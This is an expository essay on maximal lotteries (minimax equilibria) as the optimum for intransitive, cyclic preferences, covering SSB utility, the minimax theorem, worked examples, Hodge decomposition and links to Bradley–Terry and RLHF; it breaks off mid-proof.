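# Minimax Equilibria as the Optimum for Intransitive Preferences

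## What "best" can mean when preferences go in a circle

An agent's preferences are intransitive when it prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C. In the clearest case, a preference cycle, it prefers C to A. Cycles occur in majority votes, tournament results and some people's choices among gambles. They are awkward for decision theory because theorists usually take the best option to be the one ranked highest, and every option in a cycle is ranked below another.

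One solution is to let the agent choose a lottery, a probability distribution over the options. The strength of each pairwise preference becomes the payoff in a two-player game, and the optimum is the lottery with the best worst-case payoff. Game theorists call it a minimax equilibrium strategy, social choice theorists (who study collective decisions) call it a maximal lottery, and machine-learning researchers call it a von Neumann winner. No other lottery is preferred to it, and at least one such lottery exists whatever the preferences are. The proof is short, apart from one classical theorem.

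### Why a cycle has no maximal option

A preference relation specifies, for every pair of options x and y, whether the agent prefers x, prefers y, or is indifferent. It is transitive if the agent prefers x to z whenever the agent prefers x to y and y to z. An option is maximal if the agent prefers no other option on the menu to it, even if the agent is indifferent between it and all the others.

If an agent choosing among three options prefers a to b, b to c, and c to a, then no option is maximal, because for each one the agent prefers another. A scalar value function u cannot represent these preferences either. It would assign each option one number, with higher numbers for preferred options, so it would have to satisfy u(a) > u(b) > u(c) > u(a), which is impossible.

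A maximal option can exist even when preferences are not transitive. Brandl (2018), in *Zero-Sum Games in Social Choice and Game Theory*, a doctoral thesis that covers most of the theory needed for this topic, points out that every finite menu has a maximal option exactly when the preferences contain no cycles of any length. So if options are separate and indivisible, an agent with cyclic preferences will find no maximal option on some menus. But Brandl also cites Sonnenschein's 1971 theorem about menus that contain mixtures. If slight changes to the outcomes do not reverse a preference, and any mixture of two outcomes better than x is itself better than x, then every closed and bounded menu that includes all mixtures of its members has a maximal option, even if the preferences contain cycles. Brandl concludes that economists insist on transitivity partly out of technical convenience.

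### Lotteries and the strength of a preference

A lottery p gives each option x a probability p(x), and the probabilities add up to 1. Taking a for certain is also a lottery. Brandl reads the same numbers as shares of any divisible good, such as time or money, which the mathematics also allows. Half a and half b could then mean eating at restaurants a and b on alternate Fridays.

Comparing lotteries requires knowing both the direction and the strength of each preference. The comparison function φ(x, y) is positive if the agent prefers x to y, negative if the agent prefers y to x, and zero if the agent is indifferent. Its absolute value is the strength of the preference. Swapping the options flips the sign, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x), a property called skew-symmetry. It follows that φ(x, x) = 0.

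The numbers can come from many places. For a single person they might express intensity of feeling. For a population, *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026), a machine-learning paper, uses the probability that a comparison favours x minus the probability that it favours y. A small example of the same kind comes from Brandt (2022), in *Stochastic Choice and Dynamics based on Pairwise Comparisons*. Option a always beats b, b beats c two times in three, and c beats a five times in six. Subtracting losses from wins gives φ(a, b) = 1, φ(b, c) = 1/3 and φ(c, a) = 2/3, and the whole table follows by skew-symmetry:

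| φ(row, column) | Against a | Against b | Against c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option a | 0 | 1 | −2/3 |
| Option b | −1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Option c | 2/3 | −1/3 | 0 |

Now draw one option from lottery p and, independently, one from lottery q, and look up φ for the pair. The average of that number over all possible draws is

φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y).

The agent prefers p to q when this average is positive. This rule is the core of skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, a theory the decision theorist Peter Fishburn published in 1982 and supported with axioms about choice among gambles.

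An even mix of a and c beats b by ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1/3) = 1/3 and beats a by ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. But it loses to c by 1/3, the same margin by which c alone loses to b, so randomising does not by itself reduce the largest loss. An even three-way mix does better, losing to a and to c by only 1/9 each. The question is whether some lottery reduces the largest loss to zero.

### The game, and why its value is zero

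The table above is also the payoff matrix of a two-player game. Each player picks an option without seeing the other's pick. If they pick x and y, the first player receives φ(x, y) and the second receives −φ(x, y), so the payoffs sum to zero. The game is symmetric because both players have the same options and swapping their picks swaps their payoffs. Rock-paper-scissors is the familiar case, with every margin equal to 1. A mixed strategy, in which a player picks at random according to fixed probabilities, is the same thing as a lottery.

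What can the first player be sure of? If she has to commit to a single option, a risks a payoff of −2/3, b risks −1 and c risks −1/3, so −1/3 is the most she can guarantee. The second player, in the same position, can guarantee only that she gets no more than 1/3. Between the two guarantees lies a gap of 2/3. Sorin (2022), in *Value and Equilibrium*, a comparison of the two notions in his title, calls such a difference the duality gap. The minimax theorem, which the mathematician John von Neumann proved in 1928, states that the gap closes in every finite two-player zero-sum game once the players may use mixed strategies:

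maxₚ min_q φ(p, q) = min_q maxₚ φ(p, q).

The common number is the value of the game. Sorin lists several different ways to prove the theorem, including induction on the size of the game, linear programming, the separation of convex sets, and processes in which the players adjust their strategies over time.

For a symmetric game one can say what the value is without solving anything.

1. By skew-symmetry φ(p, p) = −φ(p, p), so φ(p, p) = 0. Any lottery ties with itself.
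2. Whatever lottery the first player adopts, the second can copy it and hold her to 0. So the left-hand side of the equation is at most 0.
3. Whatever lottery the second player adopts, the first can copy that and get 0. So the right-hand side is at least 0.
4. The minimax theorem makes the two sides equal, so both are 0.

Some lottery p* therefore guarantees the first player at least 0, which means that φ(p*, q) ≥ 0 for every lottery q. Since φ(q, p*) = −φ(p*, q), it follows that φ(q, p*) ≤ 0 for every q, so the agent does not prefer any lottery to p*. Such a lottery is called a maximal lottery. Brandt shows slightly more quickly that the game's value v is 0. Exchanging the players turns v into −v but leaves the game unchanged, so v = −v and v must be 0.

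To check whether a lottery p is maximal, it is enough to test it against each single option instead of every lottery q. This is because φ(p, q) is an average of φ(p, y) over the options y in q, and an average cannot be negative if none of its terms is. The exploitability of p is the largest margin by which any option beats it, and is zero exactly when p is maximal.

### Finding the lottery

For a three-option cycle there is a simple rule: the weight of each option is proportional to the margin between the other two. In Brandt's example a gets weight in proportion to φ(b, c) = 1/3, b in proportion to φ(c, a) = 2/3, and c in proportion to φ(a, b) = 1. These add up to 2, and dividing by 2 gives the lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2). Its margins are:

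- against a: 1/3 × (−1) + 1/2 × 2/3 = −1/3 + 1/3 = 0
- against b: 1/6 × 1 + 1/2 × (−1/3) = 1/6 − 1/6 = 0
- against c: 1/6 × (−2/3) + 1/3 × 1/3 = −1/9 + 1/9 = 0

The lottery ties with all three options, so no option beats it and no lottery does.

Option a has the largest win in the table but gets the smallest share, because its win over b increases the lottery's need for c. Any weight on b exposes the lottery to a, and only c, which beats a, can offset that. Since a beats b by 1 and c beats a by only 2/3, the lottery needs one and a half times as much c as b. A larger win for a over b would therefore raise c's share, not a's. The same reasoning applied to each pair of options gives the rule and fixes all the shares, so a three-option cycle has exactly one maximal lottery. The lottery must include all three options, because in any pair, one option beats the other but loses to the missing one.

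With more options, no such formula covers every case, but a computer can find the weights by solving a linear program. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1, and satisfy one linear inequality for each option, which ensures that the lottery does not lose to that option. The time needed to solve a linear program grows polynomially with the size of the table.

The solution usually gives many options zero probability. The options with positive probability form the support of the lottery, and Brandl calculates how likely each support is if the margins are random and favour neither side of any pair. Supports with an even number of options then have probability zero, and all supports with an odd number are equally likely. With three options, the lottery has a one in four chance of including all three and a three in four chance of giving all the probability to a Condorcet winner, an option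 that beats every other in pairwise comparison. On average, the support contains half the options. Real preferences are not random draws, so these figures are only a benchmark. As in the three-option case, the maximal lottery is usually unique. Brandt reports that tables with more than one are so rare among all possible tables that they have measure zero, though ties and round numbers can produce them.

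A population can approach the maximal lottery without anyone calculating it. Brandt describes a simulation with 3,000 individuals who all start as type a. In most rounds, two random individuals meet and the loser switches to the winner's type. The chances of winning are those in the example above. In the remaining 2 per cent of rounds, a random individual switches to a random type. Over 300,000 rounds, the population approaches the lottery's proportions, which here are 500 individuals of type a, 1,000 of type b and 1,500 of type c.

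### Where the idea came from

The French mathematician Émile Borel studied symmetric zero-sum games in 1921 and used mixed strategies on an enlarged version of rock-paper-scissors, but Nakayama notes in *The Dawn of Modern Theory of Games* that he did not have the minimax theorem. According to the survey *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, he suspected that some games have no value even when mixed strategies are allowed. Von Neumann's 1928 proof showed that he was wrong. Von Neumann said he had worked independently of Borel, and Kjeldsen (2001), in *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem*, thinks the dates support this. He presented the work in Göttingen in December 1926, submitted it in July 1927, and sent an announcement to Paris only in May 1928, apparently just after learning of Borel's notes. Borel communicated that announcement to the Academy of Sciences, as *Von Neumann, Ville,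 and the Minimax Theorem* records. In 1953 Maurice Fréchet nevertheless called Borel the initiator of game theory, and von Neumann replied that there had been nothing worth publishing before the theorem. The ideas were applied to preferences later. Brandt traces the idea of a randomised Condorcet winner to a paper by Kreweras from the 1960s, and the name "maximal lottery" to Fishburn in 1984. Researchers have since rediscovered the same lottery several times, nearly always under a different name.

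### Who is the second player?

An agent with circular preferences is not playing against anybody. So why should the agent guard against the worst case?

Minimax play has critics even when the opponent is real. If the other player always shows rock, the best response is paper, and a player who shows each move a third of the time wins less often than she could. Brandl and Brandt (2019), in *Justifying optimal play via consistency*, recall two older criticisms. Bacharach wrote in 1987 that von Neumann and Morgenstern's arguments for the minimax principle were suggestive but not conclusive. He also endorsed Ellsberg's earlier attack on the argument in which a player assumes, usually without good reason, that the opponent moves second and already knows her choice.

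The complaint about pessimism does not apply to preferences, because here the second player stands for the menu. Each column of the table is an alternative that the agent might have chosen. The condition φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q means that the agent prefers no available lottery to p, which is the original definition of "maximal" applied to lotteries instead of options. The "worst case" is the strongest alternative, and ordinary maximisers test their choices against that too. Someone who takes the best-paid of five jobs has checked that none of the other four pays more, and this check is not pessimistic. Ellsberg's point has force where a player could form a view about what the opponent will do, but the alternatives on a menu do not act, so there is nothing to estimate.

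Sorin points out that an equilibrium strategy is in general only a good reply to what the other player does, whereas an optimal strategy in a zero-sum game guarantees a result whatever the other player does. His example is a game of Aumann and Maschler's that is not zero-sum. In its only equilibrium, the first player mixes her two actions evenly and expects 2/3, but if the second player departs from his equilibrium strategy, her expected payoff may fall to 1/2. Mixing them one-third to two-thirds would have guaranteed her an expected 2/3. In a symmetric zero-sum game, the equilibrium strategies are also the optimal ones, so either term will do, though it is the guarantee that matters to an agent choosing alone.

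Brandl and Brandt defend minimax play without appealing to worst cases. They require three things of a player: she never plays an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does; duplicate copies of an action make no difference to her; and a strategy that is optimal for both sides in each of two games stays optimal if a coin toss will decide which of the two they play. They show that a player who meets these conditions, and expects the opponent to meet them, must play a minimax strategy. The result is attractive, but the solitary agent can do without it, since it still depends on what one player believes about another.

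One might still object that a single defeat shouldn't disqualify an option that does well in all its other comparisons. The obvious alternative standard is the Borda score, an option's total or average margin against all the others. In the example, a and c share the highest total, 1/3, and b has −2/3. But an agent who settles on a would rather have c, by 2/3, and an agent who settles on c would rather have b, by 1/3. Anyone who calls an option "best" even though the agent would give it up for another on the menu should say that they have dropped maximality as the meaning of the word.

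### An optimum that beats nothing

Strangely, a maximal lottery need not beat any other lottery. In the worked example, (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) ties with a, b and c, and so with every lottery over the three.

A maximal lottery p always ties with each option in its support, meaning each option to which it gives positive weight. Its margin against every option is at least 0. Its margin against itself is 0, and this is the weighted average of its margins against the options in its support. Since none of those margins is negative and each has positive weight, they must all be 0. *Nash without Numbers* (2026), which treats games where players have only rankings of outcomes, cites the same fact for games, where every action in the support has a payoff equal to the value, which is zero. If p uses every option, it ties with all of them, but it can strictly beat options outside its support. For instance,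 if we add to the example an option d that loses to a, b and c by 1/2 each, the same lottery remains maximal, gives d no weight, and beats it by 1/2. Brandl's results imply that a unique maximal lottery strictly beats every option outside its support.

The lottery (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) only ties with a, b and c, but it is best in the sense that it is the only lottery in the example that never loses. Its exploitability is 0, compared with 1/9 for equal thirds, 1/3 for c, 2/3 for a and 1 for b. This is a weaker sense of "best" than having a high score on a scale. It also means that indifference is not transitive, which is uncomfortable, because the agent is indifferent between the lottery and a, and between the lottery and b, yet prefers a to b. Anyone who insists that indifference be transitive will not accept the lottery as an optimum, but they have already ruled out the preferences that made it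 necessary.

### Two assumptions

The argument requires that the agent can randomise, or divide something, and that it judges the lottery as a whole before the draw. If it can only choose a, b or c outright, every option is still beaten by another, and the best it can do is take c, which limits the largest defeat to 1/3. Even with lotteries, the agent will hold one of the three options after the draw and prefer another.

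The rule also requires the agent to compare lotteries by averaging φ, which is why the sizes of the margins matter. Changing their proportions changes the answer, though multiplying them all by the same positive number does not. If φ recorded only the direction of each preference, so that all three margins in the cycle were 1, the rule would give each option a probability of one third. By the original margins, that lottery loses to a and to c. So the agent, or whoever is measuring its preferences, has to get the relative strengths right, and averages of them have to match what the agent would choose between lotteries.

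## An agent whose preferences come from a single score

The simplest test case for the equilibrium is an agent that has a scalar value function u and prefers whichever option scores higher. Its preferences form no cycles, so the best option is obvious without the equilibrium. A sensible optimum should put all its weight on that option, and the maximal lottery does. Whether maximizing u and using the maximal lottery also agree about gambles depends on how the comparison function φ relates to the scores.

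### Strength as a difference in score

Suppose first that the strength of each preference is the difference between two scores, φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Write u(p) for the expected score of a lottery p, the sum of p(x)u(x) over all options. Because the probabilities in each lottery add up to 1,

φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σᵧ p(x) q(y) [u(x) − u(y)] = u(p) − u(q).

So φ(p, q) ≥ 0 for every q exactly when u(p) ≥ u(q) for every q. The maximal lotteries are the ones with the highest expected score, which expected utility theory also recommends. If a single option has the top score, it gets probability 1. If several options share the top score, any mixture of them is maximal. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018), a paper on rating machine-learning systems, breaks such ties by taking the most even lottery, which gives the tied options equal shares. Exploitability is then the expected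 score that the agent gives up by not choosing the best option.

We can check whether such a score exists from φ alone. If it does, the differences around any three options cancel, so φ(x, y) + φ(y, z) + φ(z, x) = 0. Conversely, if this equation holds for all x, y and z, we can pick any option z as the zero point and set u(x) = φ(x, z). Then u(x) − u(y) = φ(x, z) + φ(z, y), which equals φ(x, y) by the same equation.

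*Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition to one on barter. Let φ be the logarithm of the rate at which one good exchanges for another. The margins cancel if nobody can profit by trading one good for a second, the second for a third, and the third for the first. Every good then has a price, and every exchange rate is the ratio of two prices. In Brandt's three-option cycle, the sum is 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 = 2, so no score fits.

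### The Bradley–Terry model and the Condorcet winner

The cancelling condition is stricter than transitivity. Suppose a beats b by 0.5, b beats c by 0.5 and a beats c by 0.8. These preferences are transitive, with a ranked first, b second and c third, but the margins are not differences between scores, because then a would beat c by 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

These margins come from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of turning scores into chances of winning:

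P(x beats y) = 1 / (1 + e^−[u(x) − u(y)]).

Equivalently, the odds that x beats y are e raised to the power u(x) − u(y), so adding score differences multiplies odds. If a is a 3 to 1 favourite against b, and b is a 3 to 1 favourite against c, then a is a 9 to 1 favourite against c. These odds correspond to winning chances of 75, 75 and 90 per cent, which give the margins above. Chess players' Elo ratings follow the same curve in other units, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. Developers of language models also fit this curve to people's choices between pairs of answers.

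The margin in this model is φ(x, y) = f(u(x) − u(y)), where f is increasing and odd, meaning that f(−d) = −f(d). The function f is steepest near zero and flattens out towards 1, because no option can win more than 100% of the time. This flattening doesn't change which option is best for an agent that can choose any option outright. For every y, the top-scored option t has u(t) − u(y) ≥ 0, so φ(t, y) ≥ 0 and t is maximal. The same argument works for any increasing odd f.

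The argument works even without a score, as long as some option t is a Condorcet winner, by whatever margins. Any lottery p that gives t less than probability 1 then loses to t, because φ(t, p) is the average of t's margins against the options in p, and at least one of these is positive while none is negative. So the only maximal lottery picks t with certainty. Cycles among the other options don't affect this result. Brandt also lists the mirror-image property, that an option that loses to every other gets probability 0.

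Orderings without additive scores seem to be common in practice. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) has the subtitle "Real-World Games, are Transitive, not Additive", though it also mentions cycles in the computer games StarCraft II and Dota 2. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) describes most real games as having both transitive and cyclic components. An agent that only wants the best option can ignore these distinctions as long as one option beats every other, because the equilibrium then selects that option.

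### When the agent cannot have the top score for certain

The agreement can fail when the options are risky. Suppose S always yields an outcome with score 1, while R yields an outcome with score 0 with probability 0.6 and one with score 100 with probability 0.4. R's expected score is 40, so an agent that maximises expected score takes R. But suppose φ comes from counting wins, where a judge draws one outcome from each option and always picks the one with the higher score. S then wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, so its margin over R is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the equilibrium on a menu of S and R is S with probability 1.

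The two methods disagree because counting wins gives R's win by 99 the same weight as S's win by 1. If φ were the difference in score, R would beat S by 39. A judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model would also favour R, though narrowly. Such a judge often errs when the gap is only 1, so S beats an outcome of 0 only 73 per cent of the time and wins about 44 per cent of all comparisons. If every score were multiplied by ten, however, the judge would almost never err, and S would again win nearly 60 per cent of comparisons, though R's expected score would still be forty times as high.

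Only a straight line for f prevents such disagreements for every gamble. Suppose a gamble scores either d₁ above a sure outcome or d₂ below it. If the odds of scoring above are d₂ to d₁, the two options have equal expected scores and should tie, which requires d₂ f(d₁) = d₁ f(d₂). This must hold for all gaps, so f(d)/d must be constant.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives a condition under which the problem disappears. The paper studies agents that learn a policy, a rule for choosing actions, from people's comparisons of trajectories, the sequences of situations and actions that a policy produces. It notes that the von Neumann winner is the optimal policy if the comparisons come from a score and the transitions are deterministic, meaning that an action in a given situation has only one possible result. The agent can then be certain of producing the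 top-scored trajectory, so the argument about top-scored options applies. With random transitions, a policy may be like R, a gamble in which the best trajectory is only one possible outcome.

Wang and colleagues also give an example in which the comparisons do not determine which action has the higher expected score. There are three final states. The first always beats the other two, and the second always beats the third. One action leads to the first or the third state with equal probability, and another always leads to the second. Scores of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these comparisons, and so do scores of 1, 0 and −0.5. The risky action has an expected score of −0.25 on the first set of scores and 0.25 on the second, while the safe action has 0 on both, so a maximiser would have to know which scores are right. The equilibrium depends only on the comparisons. Each action beats the other half the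 time, so they tie, and any mixture of them is maximal.

An agent should take R over S if its scores measure how much better one outcome is than another. In that case, building φ by counting wins discards information that the agent had. But if only wins and losses are known, the number 100 is just a label for the best of three outcomes. Replacing it with 2 would fit the same comparisons and lower R's expected score to 0.8, below that of S.

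Wang and colleagues recover the sizes of the gaps from wins and losses by assuming a known curve whose slope never falls below some positive bound. The gap can then be calculated from the frequency of wins, as it can from odds of 3 to 1 in the Bradley–Terry model. But the Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat for large gaps, so it takes a huge number of comparisons to tell a gap of 99 from one of 100. Wang and colleagues point out that the slope can shrink exponentially with the length of the task, so their guarantee requires a very large number of comparisons.

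Counting wins can create a cycle even when the agent's preferences come from a single score. Suppose we add an option T that yields 2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. T beats S 60 per cent of the time and S beats R 60 per cent of the time, but R beats T 64 per cent of the time, because R wins whenever it yields 100 and also when it yields 0 and T yields −1. By the rule for three-option cycles, S gets probability 7/17 and R and T get 5/17 each, although R's expected score is 40 and T's is 0.8. Transitive preferences over outcomes can thus lead to cyclic preferences over lotteries, an effect that Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, call the Steinhaus–Trybuła paradox.

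### Fitting a score to a cycle

What if someone insists on a score even though none fits? A natural method is least squares, which picks the numbers s(x) whose differences come closest to the margins. Jiang and colleagues show that if the data cover every pair equally, the best-fitting score of an option is its average margin:

s(x) = (1/n) Σᵧ φ(x, y),

where n is the number of options and the sum includes the option's zero margin against itself. This is the Borda score again, which also serves as a voting rule. Dividing the totals in Brandt's example by 3 gives 1/9 for a, −2/9 for b and 1/9 for c. Subtracting the score differences from the margins leaves a remainder:

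| Pair | Margin φ | Score difference | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| b against c | 1/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |
| c against a | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The remainder is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 2/3. Every table of margins splits uniquely in this way into a score part and a cyclic part, which is called the combinatorial Hodge decomposition. In the score part, each margin is the difference between two options' scores, so the margins from a to b to c and back to a add up to zero. In the cyclic part, each option's margins against the others add up to zero, and no assignment of scores can account for any of this part.

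The sum of the squared margins equals the sum of squares for the score part plus the sum of squares for the cyclic part. Here the total is 1 + 1/9 + 4/9 = 14/9, of which the score part contributes 2/9 and the cyclic part 12/9, so the fitted score accounts for one seventh of the total. Jiang and colleagues treat the size of the remainder as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking and conclude that when it is large, no reasonable overall ranking exists. They add that the inconsistency need not be an error in the data, because a group, or a person who judges by several criteria, may really have inconsistent preferences.

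In this example the ranking misleads. The fitted scores tie a with c and put b last, though the equilibrium gives b probability 1/3. One can see how the two parts combine by rewriting the rule for three-option cycles. If k is the strength of the pure cycle, here 2/3, then

p(a) = 1/3 + [s(b) − s(c)] / (3k),

and the formulas for b and c follow by moving each letter one step round the cycle. Surprisingly, an option's own score does not appear in the formula for its share. Option b gets exactly 1/3 because the other two have equal scores. Its own low score shifts probability from a to c instead, because it weakens b's win over c and strengthens a's win over b.

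This formula holds only while the cycle lasts. Balduzzi and colleagues start from a pure cycle of strength 1 and add score differences from the scores ε, 0 and −ε. As long as ε is below 1/2, the shares are (1 + ε)/3, (1 − 2ε)/3 and (1 + ε)/3, so the option with the lowest score gets as much as the one with the highest. Once ε passes 1/2, the first option beats both of the others, and the lottery jumps from nearly (1/2, 0, 1/2) to (1, 0, 0). A tiny error in measuring the margins can therefore change the lottery greatly, which is a drawback for anyone who wants a stable answer. But the changed lottery is only slightly worse by the agent's own preferences. Balduzzi and colleagues show that if each margin is wrong by at most some amount, a lottery that is maximal for the wrong margins loses to nothing by more than that amount under the true margins.

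A fitted score can pick the wrong option even when there is no preference cycle. Let a beat both b and c by 0.1, and let b beat c by 1. The equilibrium is a, the Condorcet winner. The average margins are about 0.07 for a, 0.3 for b and −0.37 for c, so b gets the highest fitted score even though it loses to a. Yet the fit is not bad, since the score part accounts for about two thirds of the squared margins.

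Option b scores highly because it beats c by a large margin, yet the agent has no reason to choose c. An option's average margin is its margin against a lottery that gives every option the same probability, so maximising the fitted score means choosing the best reply to an opponent who picks from the menu at random. The equilibrium lottery, by contrast, is a best reply to itself. If φ consists only of score differences, the same option is the best reply to every opponent, but if φ has a cyclic part, the best reply depends on the opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) run into this problem in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* when they train game-playing programs. They want the programs to get stronger, but in a game with cycles it is unclear which opponents the programs should get stronger against.

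A cyclic part does not always mean that preferences are circular, because it depends on the scale used to measure strength. Balduzzi and colleagues split the logarithms of the odds instead of the margins. On their scale a Bradley–Terry agent has no cyclic part, so odds of 3 to 1, 3 to 1 and 9 to 1 give ln 3 + ln 3 = ln 9. The margins from the same odds are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which have a cyclic part of strength 1/15. But log odds are infinite when one option always wins, as a does against b in Brandt's example, so they do not suit every case.

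Scores remain useful when cycles occur only within groups of similar options. Jiang and colleagues imagine many gourmets who reach no consensus about hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or about caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who almost all prefer the second group to the first. A score ranks the two groups correctly and is unreliable only within them. If every dish in the second group beats every dish in the first, the maximal lottery gives the first group no probability and resolves any cycle within the second by mixing its dishes.

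### From expected utility to SSB utility

Three nested theories describe how an agent compares lotteries, and each relies less on a single score than the one before. The narrowest is expected utility, where φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). Preferences over lotteries are then transitive and satisfy the independence axiom, which means that if the agent prefers p to q, it also prefers a coin toss between p and any third lottery r to a coin toss between q and r.

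Weighted linear utility keeps transitivity but gives up independence. Each option has a positive weight w(x) as well as a score, and φ(x, y) = w(x) w(y) [u(x) − u(y)]. Multiplying out the averages shows that the agent prefers p to q exactly when V(p) > V(q), where

V(p) = Σₓ p(x) w(x) u(x) / Σₓ p(x) w(x).

So V still gives each lottery a single score, and the maximal lotteries are those with the highest score. V differs from an ordinary expected value because it gives options with large weights more influence than their probabilities alone would.

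For example, suppose a bad option has score 0 and weight 2, a fair one has score 0.4 and weight 1, and a good one has score 1 and weight 1. An even gamble between good and bad has V = 0.5/1.5 = 1/3, so the agent prefers the fair option, with V = 0.4. Mixing each choice evenly with the bad option lowers the fair option to V = 0.2/1.5, or about 0.133, and the gamble to V = 0.25/1.75, or about 0.143. The agent now prefers the gamble, which violates independence. If all weights were equal, this reversal could not happen, and the theory would reduce to expected utility.

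SSB utility allows φ to be any skew-symmetric function. Brandl and Brandt describe it as generalising expected utility without requiring independence or transitivity. Only this widest theory fits preferences that cycle among the options themselves, as in Brandt's example. It is also the only one that fits the agent that counts wins, which prefers S to R, R to T and T to S even though every outcome it might receive has a score.

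| Theory | φ(x, y) | Transitive over lotteries? | Independence? | Maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | u(x) − u(y) | Always | Always | Highest expected u |
| Weighted linear utility | w(x) w(y) [u(x) − u(y)] | Always | Not always | Highest V |
| SSB utility | Any skew-symmetric function | Not always | Not always | Minimax equilibrium |

The minimax equilibrium is the optimum in all three theories, but under the first two an agent never has to randomise to reach it. The value V of a mixture lies between the lowest and highest values of its component lotteries, so no mixture can beat the best single item on the menu. Mixing becomes necessary only when no item on the menu is at least as good as every other.

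## A person choosing among gambles

Fishburn meant SSB utility as a theory of one person choosing among gambles. An observer can see only which gambles she takes, not a table of margins, so the theory needs conditions on her choices that ensure she acts as if she were averaging some comparison function φ.

### The axioms and what they reveal

Write p ≻ q if she prefers lottery p to lottery q, and p ~ q if she is indifferent. For each lottery p, let U(p) be the set of lotteries she prefers to p, L(p) the set of lotteries to which she prefers p, and I(p) the set of lotteries that tie with p. Brandl and Brandt impose three conditions:

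- **Continuity:** U(p) and L(p) are open sets. If she prefers q to p, she still does after a small enough change in the probabilities.
- **Convexity:** U(p), L(p), U(p) ∪ I(p) and L(p) ∪ I(p) are convex sets. If she prefers both q and r to p, she also prefers every mixture of q and r to p, and likewise for "worse", "at least as good" and "at most as good".
- **Symmetry:** if q ~ ½p + ½r and λp + (1 − λ)r ~ ½p + ½q, then λr + (1 − λ)p ~ ½r + ½q, for any λ between 0 and 1.

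Symmetry requires two measurements of how p compares with r to agree. Suppose she prefers p to q and q to r, and is indifferent between q and an even mixture of p and r. Then φ(p, q) and φ(q, r) have the same value, s. The second indifference shows how p compares with r, because λ/(1 − λ) = 1 + φ(p, r)/s. For an expected utility maximiser, φ(p, r) is 2s, so λ is 3/4. If instead φ(p, r) is −s/2, so that her preferences form a cycle, λ is 1/3. The third indifference repeats the measurement with p and r swapped, and symmetry requires the same λ. Fishburn said he was unsure whether the axiom was a convention or a testable hypothesis. It seems testable, since a person could give 3/4 in the first measurement and 2/3 in the second.

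Brandl and Brandt prove that preferences satisfy these three conditions exactly when some skew-symmetric φ represents them, meaning that p ≻ q if and only if φ(p, q) > 0, where φ(p, q) is the average defined earlier. Fishburn's own theorem used slightly different conditions. The function φ is unique up to multiplication by a positive number, so her choices determine the ratios between the margins, and the maximal lottery depends only on those ratios.

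In Brandt's example, a beats b by 1, b beats c by 1/3 and c beats a by 2/3. An observer could recover these proportions from two indifferences, without asking the person how strongly she feels. If she is indifferent between b for certain and a gamble that gives a with probability 1/4 and c with probability 3/4, then ¼φ(a, b) = ¾φ(b, c), so a's margin over b is three times b's margin over c. If she is also indifferent between a for certain and a gamble that gives c with probability 3/5 and b with probability 2/5, then φ(c, a) is two thirds of φ(a, b). These proportions determine the maximal lottery, which gives a, b and c with probabilities 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

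### Why independence has to go

Neither transitivity nor independence is on the list. In this theory the two stand or fall together for anyone with a preference cycle. Hara, Ok and Riella (2015), in *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, point out that SSB utility allows intransitive preferences only through violations of independence. In Brandt's example the person prefers b to c. If we mix each of them evenly with a, the margin of the first mixture over the second is

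¼[φ(b, c) + φ(b, a) + φ(a, c)] = ¼(1/3 − 1 − 2/3) = −1/3,

so she now prefers the mixture that contains c. Every three-option cycle contains a reversal like this one. Take the pair with the smallest margin and mix both options evenly with the third. The two larger margins then count against the winner and together outweigh its win.

A person who kept independence would be worse off, because she would have no optimum in a three-option cycle. Any lottery gives positive probability to at least one option, and some other option beats that one. If she moves the first option's probability to the one that beats it, the rest of the lottery is unchanged, so by independence she prefers the new lottery. Under SSB utility, she need not prefer it. If she starts from (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and moves all of b's probability to a, the new lottery only ties with the old one, even though she prefers a to b.

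Hara and colleagues study expected utility theory with independence but without transitivity. A person then has several utility functions, grouped into coalitions, and weakly prefers p to q if every coalition contains a function that gives p at least as much expected utility as q. They show that if such preferences are continuous, complete and free of cycles, one of the sure prizes is best, so the person doesn't need to randomise. Randomising also doesn't help when three options form a cycle.

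The usual defence of independence, that a common component should not affect a choice, assumes that one coin settles both gambles. If she is choosing between a coin toss for p or r and a coin toss for q or r, then on tails she gets r either way, so r is only ever compared with r. In SSB utility the two lotteries are drawn independently, so r from one may be compared with p or q from the other. This difference causes the theory's most serious problem, discussed below.

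### An optimum, and consistent choices, without a ranking

Sonnenschein's theorem implies that, under continuity and convexity, every closed, bounded and convex menu has a maximal lottery. (A menu is convex if it includes all mixtures of its members.) For SSB utility, this also follows from the minimax theorem, but Sonnenschein's theorem doesn't require symmetry or a function φ. It uses only the half of the continuity axiom that makes the sets L(p) open and the half of the convexity axiom that makes the sets U(p) convex.

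One way to prove it starts by defining K(y), for each lottery y on the menu, as the set of lotteries on the menu that y is not preferred to.

1. Each K(y) is closed, because L(y) is open.
2. Let z be any mixture of y₁, …, yₙ. Then z belongs to at least one of K(y₁), …, K(yₙ). If it belonged to none, she would prefer every yᵢ to z, so by convexity she would prefer their mixture to z. But their mixture is z itself.
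3. Given this, a classical lemma of Knaster, Kuratowski and Mazurkiewicz says that K(y₁), …, K(yₙ) have a point in common.
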